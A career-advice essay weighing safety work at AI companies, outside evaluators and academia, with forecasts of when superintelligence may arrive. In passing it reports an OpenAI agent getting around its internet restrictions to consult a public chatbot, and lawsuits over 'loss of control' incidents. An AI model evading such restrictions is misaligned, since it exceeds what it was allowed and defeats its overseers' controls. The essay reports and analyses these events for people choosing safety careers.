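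OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. By then it had concluded that the model did reach the critical level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and at first gave access only to businesses, so that they could fix their own weaknesses. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative. The tests therefore affected the date and conditions of the release but did not prevent it.

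A company can still use a model privately if it isn't released to the public. Mint notes that many of the publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions to consult a public chatbot. Decisions about training and internal use, which outsiders usually learn of only afterwards, may matter more than decisions about releases.

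A person who joins a safety team is responsible for only part of what the team achieves. OpenAI would still have tested GPT-6.1 Astra if any one of its employees had worked elsewhere. Someone who designs a test that catches a problem everyone else would have missed, or persuades managers that a failed test should block a release, has much more influence than someone who helps run existing tests.

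### Promises a company can withdraw

Staff can also write rules that other companies copy, and so change practices across the industry faster than most professors have. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before building or releasing more capable models. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) suggests that this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced similar policies within about a year.

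But a company can change such a policy after adopting it. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

This counts against the case for working inside a company, because Anthropic has attracted an unusually large number of people who worry about AI risk. They may have objected and lost, or many may have agreed with the change on the grounds that a company that pauses alone falls behind less careful rivals. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. That fits the second explanation, and suggests that even a chief executive feels unable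 to act on the largest question, how fast to go, without competitors or governments.

### Resignations and open letters

Employees who can't persuade their company can resign. In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than people, resigned over a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly didn't provide it. The company dissolved the team after the resignations.

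The resignations embarrassed OpenAI and helped a competitor. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, moved to Anthropic to do much the same job. Fortune (2024) took this as a sign that a company's commitment to safety might become important in competing for researchers, some of whom could reportedly get pay packages of up to $10 million. A threat to resign is therefore most effective when the person making it is hard to replace.

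A threat to leave is more powerful when many employees make it together. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in autumn 2023, alleging that he had been dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, and he returned and replaced the board. The staff had more power than the board that was supposed to hold the company to its mission. Someone who hopes to make a company safer through its employees has to persuade a large share of them first.

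In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to pace the technology's development, according to a Bloomberg report. That is a lot of people to criticise their own industry publicly, but even if they all worked at Anthropic, they would make up only about a fifth of its staff. They appealed to the government, which suggests that they didn't expect their employers to slow down voluntarily. Amodei called for a slower pace two months later, but the Hugging Face break-in happened in between or at about the same time, so the letter's effect is impossible to isolate.

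Former employees may not be free to speak. OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or even acknowledge the agreements' existence, until a public outcry ended the practice in May 2024. Anthropic also used similar secret agreements and has since abandoned them. 80,000 Hours warns that companies could still put pressure on former staff, and advises readers not to take a job mainly to influence a company's culture or decisions. It regards such influence as a bonus if the work is useful anyway.

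### What outside evaluators can change

Nonprofits such as METR can publish what they find, and a critical report can embarrass a company or alert a regulator. Their influence depends on how much they see and whether readers believe they are independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help attackers. It therefore wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. The public still has to take those conclusions partly on trust, but the evaluators have less to gain than the company does.

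OpenAI's narrower version of the arrangement has disappointed some researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four outside organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

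These rules weaken one of the main ways an evaluator could have influence. A worried employee who has lost an internal argument might want to tell an outsider where to look, but will be less willing if the employer has to know. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

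Observers disagree about why OpenAI agreed to this. thezvi gave the company credit because nobody was forcing it, while ITPro wrote that political pressure had forced it to agree. OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. California was also suing OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and that the company put growth before safety. The lawsuit and the accord suggest that evaluators gain access partly because governments are paying attention, so people who influence governments may also help evaluators.

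As far as has been announced, none of these agreements lets the evaluator block a release. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari) reports that most testing still takes place inside the companies. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes open questions about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. A company that dislikes an outside evaluator's finding can plausibly reply that the method is unproven, which is harder to do when its own staff produced the result.

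A government institute has more direct access to ministers, which is how Irving came to help word the Seoul Commitments. But its staff work for the government they advise, so they aren't free to campaign against government policy.

### Professors who advise governments

Academics can influence governments by testifying, joining advisory panels or summarising evidence. The International AI Safety Report is the most prominent attempt to summarise the evidence on advanced AI for governments. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the report, which governments agreed to after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies.

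The report reviews the evidence on AI risks but doesn't recommend particular policies. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support, but also easier to ignore. Bo and colleagues note that it calls for better evidence on the scale of harm from deepfakes and the effects of AI manipulation. Such a request can affect what funders and researchers do next, but doesn't oblige a company to change anything. The report's effect on laws is hard to trace.

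Geoffrey Hinton's influence came from both universities and industry. His research helped create modern machine learning, and he worked part-time at Google for about ten years. He left in 2023 to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. His warnings attracted attention partly because he had been an insider and seemed to have no commercial reason to give them. Someone who had spent the same years only criticising the industry would probably have had a smaller audience.

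An ordinary professor can't expect as much influence as Hinton or Bengio. They shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, and Hinton later won a Nobel prize. A new lecturer in the same department has the protection of academic freedom but doesn't get the invitations they do. The lecturer might contribute a chapter to an expert report, or testify to a parliamentary committee as Krueger did, but one witness among many rarely decides what a committee recommends.

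Like Krueger, who left to campaign, Bengio found that a university was not enough for what he wanted to do. In 2025 he founded LawZero, which aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It is a nonprofit partly to protect the work from commercial and government pressure. Bengio's academic standing helped give LawZero credibility from the start, but building a new kind of AI takes more engineers and computing power than a university department can easily assemble.

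Company leaders often have more direct access to governments. 80,000 Hours has the impression that AI companies were instrumental in bringing about the 2023 US executive order on safe AI. It also acknowledges the conflict of interest when companies help to write rules for themselves and their competitors. A later president revoked the order in 2025, so even successful influence may not last. Company executives also signed the White House Accord, committing their own companies to its terms. An ordinary safety researcher at one of these companies has some chance of influencing what executives ask governments for, but doesn't take part in those discussions.

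### Do people trust professors more?

Americans seem to trust university researchers somewhat more than technology companies to develop AI in the public interest. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, compared with 49% for the US military and 44% for technology companies.

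The survey took place in 2018, before ChatGPT and the incidents of 2026, so both the level of trust and the gap may have changed. The question was also about who should develop AI, not whose warnings to believe. The Pew survey on trust in scientists that Transformer cites doesn't separate academics from company researchers.

A company scientist's warning that a model is dangerous is probably more convincing than the same warning from a professor who has never used the model, because it goes against the employer's interest. Listeners have an obvious reason to doubt the scientist's claim that a model is safe. Professors have the advantage when asking for regulation that companies oppose, because few employees can do that without thinking about their jobs.

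### Industry money in universities

The case for academic independence is weaker if academics also take the companies' money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding it could trace had received money from large technology companies. It compares this with the tobacco industry's funding of medical research, which helped that industry improve its image and influence what scientists studied.

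The finding doesn't mean that these professors were biased, and professors whose funding is easy to trace may not be typical. Some kinds of company money also carry more risk than others. A contribution to a fund whose managers choose the projects, like OpenAI's to the UK's Alignment Project, gives the company little control over any one professor. A renewable grant to a single laboratory gives it much more, because a professor who publishes an unwelcome result may lose the money for students' salaries. Consulting fees and shares carry even more risk, because the professor personally gains when the company does well.

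Researchers can depend on AI companies without taking their money. A university group may need a company's computing credits, its newest model or its engineers as co-authors. Students may hope to work at the company after graduating, and a supervisor may hesitate to spoil their chances. Safety nonprofits have similar ties, through free access to models and donors who have invested in AI.

A tenured professor who declines company money still has unusual freedom, but not every professor is in that position. Anyone choosing an academic post for its independence should find out who pays for the group's students and computers.

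### The dispute over joining a frontier AI company

People who worry about superintelligence disagree strongly about whether to work for the companies trying to build it. 80,000 Hours thinks that jobs there in safety research, information security and some kinds of policy work are among the best available for reducing risk, but it expects the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies to speed up progress towards dangerous systems. These include jobs in sales and fundraising as well as research, because anything that makes the company more successful gives it more money to build the next model.

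Critics extend the argument to safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models easier to control but also much more useful, and so arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours accepts this but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall. A good safety team can also help a company recruit. If Fortune was right that researchers prefer companies that take safety seriously, some of the people the team attracts will end up making models more powerful.

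Some people defend even capabilities jobs, arguing that one extra person makes little difference. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours said that about 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021, so one more would add only 1/6,000. This probably understates the effect at a frontier company, where far fewer people work on the largest models. The same adviser thought that the skills and connections a person gained could help safety much more later.

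Another common defence is that if Ana turns down a harmful job, the company may hire Ben, who would do almost as much harm. 80,000 Hours doesn't find this reassuring. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talented people, so the company may well hire Ben even if Ana takes the job, in which case all the harm she does is extra. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong moral case against doing harmful work even if someone else would do it.

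There are also arguments for speed. If chips keep accumulating while research slows, later progress could be more sudden, leaving less time to study each generation of models. An unusually careful company might also keep less careful ones from taking the lead. 80,000 Hours takes both possibilities seriously but still thinks people should generally avoid work that mainly speeds up AI progress.

Its assessment draws on three surveys of people it considers experts, but was last substantially updated in August 2024, before Anthropic dropped its pledge. One source it cites on how companies can reduce risk is by Holden Karnofsky. It discloses that he co-founded Coefficient Giving, its largest funder, and is married to Anthropic's president. These ties don't make the advice wrong, but few people in the debate are entirely independent.

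Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character and values of its model Claude. He joined even though, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He also believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them to try.

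Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can study the newest models, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He distrusts any version of this argument that relies on the company doing these things at great cost to its business. He also doesn't think Anthropic's overall effect settles whether he should work there, because one person's work can be good inside an institution that is harmful overall. He knows people at less careful organisations who he thinks are right to stay.

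He planned for several objections. He negotiated the right to write freely about AI, needing approval only for writing about his work at Anthropic. He intends to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave, and to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company. He accepts that informal pressure could still affect what he says. He has a weaker answer to the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, and calls his decision "biting the bullet".

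One commenter thought the essay read like a complete case against taking the job, and that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, which was to work for an international treaty that could restrain Anthropic and its competitors, perhaps by speaking to academics. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently. Carlsmith did discuss efforts to restrain AI development. He supports them but doesn't want to rely on them alone, and he thinks people inside a company can help by sharing evidence of danger and backing regulation.

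The disagreement depends partly on whether a company would listen to its employees when it mattered. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the AI race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A commenter asked whether investors would then replace the chief executive. Another replied that, as of November 2024, a trust set up to protect the company's mission controlled three of the five board seats, but that a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust's structure and then the board. Shareholders might therefore be able to overrule an employee who had persuaded every colleague.

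## How does the answer depend on when superintelligence might arrive?

Going by forecasts made in 2026, a doctorate started in 2027 could finish decades before superintelligence arrives or several years too late. The date matters most to people who would have to start an academic career, and less to established professors, who can use their position now.

### How long academic training takes

A doctorate takes four to six years, so a student who starts in autumn 2027 will finish between 2031 and 2033. After about two years of postdoctoral work, they would start as a professor between 2033 and 2035, and their first doctoral students would finish between 2037 and 2041. Krueger's case for academia depends on training students and having a professor's standing, so a beginner would wait at least six years for the standing and ten for the first graduates.

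Reaching a permanent academic post can take longer. In *Leaving academia*, Henley (2022) describes spending six and a half years in graduate school and three and a half as a professor working towards tenure, then resigning out of unhappiness with the job. This is one person's experience, but it shows that ten years of preparation doesn't guarantee a permanent post.

An existing professor can move a current student onto a safety problem this term or testify to a parliamentary committee next month, but new students take years to train. In *AI x-risk reduction*, Krueger thought academia became a clear win if AGI was at least 5 to 10 years away. A commenter asked whether that assumed starting a tenure-track job immediately, and whether the range would be more like 10 to 15 years for someone starting a doctorate. Krueger apparently agreed. For people starting in 2027, his rule favours academia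 for a new professor if AGI arrives after about 2032 to 2037, and for a new doctoral student if it arrives after about 2037 to 2042.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. These dates conflict less than the 22-year gap suggests.

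OpenAI's date is its target for building a system that does research on deep learning and alignment under human supervision. The panel's AGI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would also have to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The question was when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. OpenAI could reach its target in 2028 with an expensive internal system that is no good at running a law firm, and the panel would rightly say that AGI hadn't arrived.

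Neither definition describes superintelligence. But an automated AI researcher might speed up all the later steps towards it, so anyone worried about an intelligence explosion has reason to plan around the earlier milestone.

There is also a wide range around the panel's median. Its experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Together these imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, a few years after a student starting now would graduate. The panel may have been too cautious about the near future. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open in May.

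In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published much shorter timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. All of them expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

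The same group has revised its forecast twice. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in early 2025, described AGI arriving in 2027. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), in February 2026 the group judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as expected and moved the date to between 2029 and 2032. Less than three months before the November update, its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A student who chose a degree based on the February forecast would have had to reconsider before the end of the first term.

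### How strong is the evidence for 2027?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the new forecast most. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

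Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which adds 0.7, or roughly 80% of the extra 0.9. Even on their model's most aggressive settings, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%. Several simple extrapolations then date the arrival of the superhuman researcher to between July 2027 and mid-2028.

The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. With 1.4, the part due to AI would be only about 1.3. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main steps. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown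 Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He summarised METR's findings as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could by default accelerate further.

Superintelligence could arrive in 2027, but it would be unwise to treat that date as settled. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five groups of experts and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years, and that none of the forecasts is especially reliable. Someone choosing a career therefore has to plan for a range of dates.

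### Which future should a person plan for?

Krueger argued in 2022 that it is a mistake to plan only for the likeliest date, and that people should also ask in which futures their work could make a difference. If AGI arrives very soon, he thought, humanity might be doomed whatever anyone does, whereas a later arrival might leave more room to act. He also thought that futures with short timelines might be less neglected because so many people were already planning for them. He still saw academia as the best way to train people quickly and give them credentials, and expected this to be worth more than direct work even on fairly short timelines.

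A commenter drew the opposite conclusion. If AGI is 20 years away rather than five, the field will have longer to grow, and nearly 1,000 times as much total work might go into the problem, so one person's work would be a far smaller part of the total.

The commenter's reasoning depends on uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Suppose it is equally likely to take 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 researcher-years. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 more researcher-years and covers one more possibility, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 takes 90,000 more and also covers only one. Each of those 90,000 researcher-years therefore adds a tenth as much to the chance of success as each of the 9,000. To reject this conclusion, Krueger would need to be fairly sure that success is close to impossible on short timelines, or to know quite precisely how much work is needed.

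The commenter's final guess was that impact becomes 10 times less valuable with each decade of delay. They divided a factor of 20 for the field's growth by a factor of 2 because later work might be more tractable. Another commenter suggested a factor of 3 to 5 per decade but didn't think 10 was crazy.

The growth guess has held up well so far. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on technical approaches to existential risk from AI in 2022, and more recently that around 1,000 work on alignment and control. If the two estimates are comparable, the field grew 3.3-fold in about four years, a rate that would multiply it by 20 in a decade. That pace may not last, but automated research could make the total amount of safety work grow even faster.

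The commenter did allow an exception for very effective field-building, which could outweigh the penalty. A professor whose students go on to train others might qualify, if there is enough time to train two generations of students.

### What a five-year delay has to earn

If work loses value by a factor of D per decade, a delay of t years divides its value by D^(t/10). A five-year doctorate therefore divides the value by the square root of D. To make up for the delay, a graduate must achieve about 1.7 times as much as they would have by starting now if D = 3, and about 3.2 times as much if D = 10.

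Those figures apply only if superintelligence doesn't arrive during the delay. If there is a 40% chance that it does, the graduate has to achieve 2.9 to 5.3 times as much in the cases where it doesn't.

However, people also do useful work during a doctorate. Suppose one person takes a safety job now and does one unit of useful work a year. An equally able person spends five years on a doctorate, doing half a unit a year, and is then more productive for the rest of their career. Both stop contributing when superintelligence arrives. The table shows how many years away superintelligence must be for the second person's total work to match the first's. The inputs are invented.

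| Yearly output after the doctorate | No discount | Factor of 3 per decade | Factor of 10 per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 10 years | 17 years | Never |
| 2 units | 7.5 years | 9 years | Never |
| 3 units | 6 years | 7 years | 8 years |

The answer depends as much on the discount as on when superintelligence arrives. If the discount is a factor of 10, a doctorate that doubles a person's productivity isn't justified, even if superintelligence never arrives.

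People who agree on when superintelligence might arrive can still disagree about whether to do a doctorate if they discount later work differently. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to be 2 or 24 years away, and the doctorate doubles later output. Without a discount, the doctorate is clearly better, averaging 20.8 units of output against 13 for starting now, because nearly all the working years fall in the 24-year case. If work loses value by a factor of 3 per decade, the doctorate is still slightly better, at 6.0 against 5.1. If the factor is 10, starting now is better, at 3.0 against 2.5.

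### If AI does the research

The table assumes that the graduate's skills will still be useful in 2032. Parts of a junior researcher's job are already changing. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Agents write code, monitor experiments and fix broken tools, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with technical problems. But people still set the research priorities, and they had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

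Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on a whole research project. They took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote those submissions then graded the agents' results as if they were conference papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

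The agents did all the engineering without help, including debugging rented processors and running hundreds of experiments. Their initial ideas resembled the authors' ideas, but they lacked judgement. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When an experiment failed, they narrowed their claims instead of designing a better test. When automated reviewers criticised the work, they mostly added caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, although it used up its budget in just over two days.

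The experiment covered only two projects, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and METR's evidence of acceleration comes from internal models newer than the ones they tested.

The study didn't look at careers, but it suggests which skills will keep their value longest. A junior contributor who mainly turns someone else's plan into code is doing work that agents already do well. Deciding which question is worth asking and when to abandon an approach is harder to automate, and 80,000 Hours sees practice at this as the main benefit of a doctorate. This favours the degree, unless agents learn to do this too before the student finishes. But people may learn judgement by doing the tedious engineering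 themselves, in which case students who hand it all to agents may learn less.

AI agents weaken the case for working as a professor in order to train many researchers. Ten trained students add less if one student with good judgement and a lot of computing power can do the work of several. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives before the ten graduate, they will add very little as researchers, though some could still advise governments or check what the AI systems produce.

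Universities will struggle to afford the computing power. The median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600 worth of agents a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, a group of six would spend $900,000 a year on agents, more than the $797,000 total budget of the university group in the earlier example. Agents may help a doctoral student with engineering that nobody else in the department has time to teach, but a student at a company will probably have many more of them.

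### Current advice on starting a doctorate

80,000 Hours says the decision doesn't depend much on timelines. It thinks personal fit usually matters more than a few years' delay, and that people spend the first couple of years of any career learning the basics anyway. With a good supervisor and topic, a doctoral student's work might be as useful as what they would have done elsewhere. If so, the student in the example above produces a full unit a year instead of half, no output is lost during the doctorate, and even a small gain in later productivity justifies it.

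That is the strongest part of the advice, and applicants can check it by asking a supervisor what they would work on in the first year and whether that work would still matter if they never finished the degree. A student who has to spend three years on an unrelated topic before reaching alignment is relying heavily on superintelligence arriving late.

The advice assumes a longer timeline, though. It treats AI that transforms society by the end of the 2030s as plausible, which would leave a new graduate several years to work. If the November forecast is right, a student who starts in autumn 2027 might have only months.

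80,000 Hours also points out that students can drop out if they learn that superintelligence is near, but they may learn this late. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected AI companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The models behind the acceleration that METR measured were unreleased. A doctoral student who plans to leave when the evidence is clear should stay in touch with people inside the companies and know in advance which job they would leave for.

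Short timelines don't automatically favour a safety organisation either. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they call for an industry-wide pause, then an international agreement. If they are right, a new recruit to a safety team may have too little time to produce a useful method, while a well-known professor can argue for the pause immediately. The date also depends partly on such efforts, since the 2027 forecast assumes no substantial slowdown. A successful campaign would give today's students more time to finish their training and use it.
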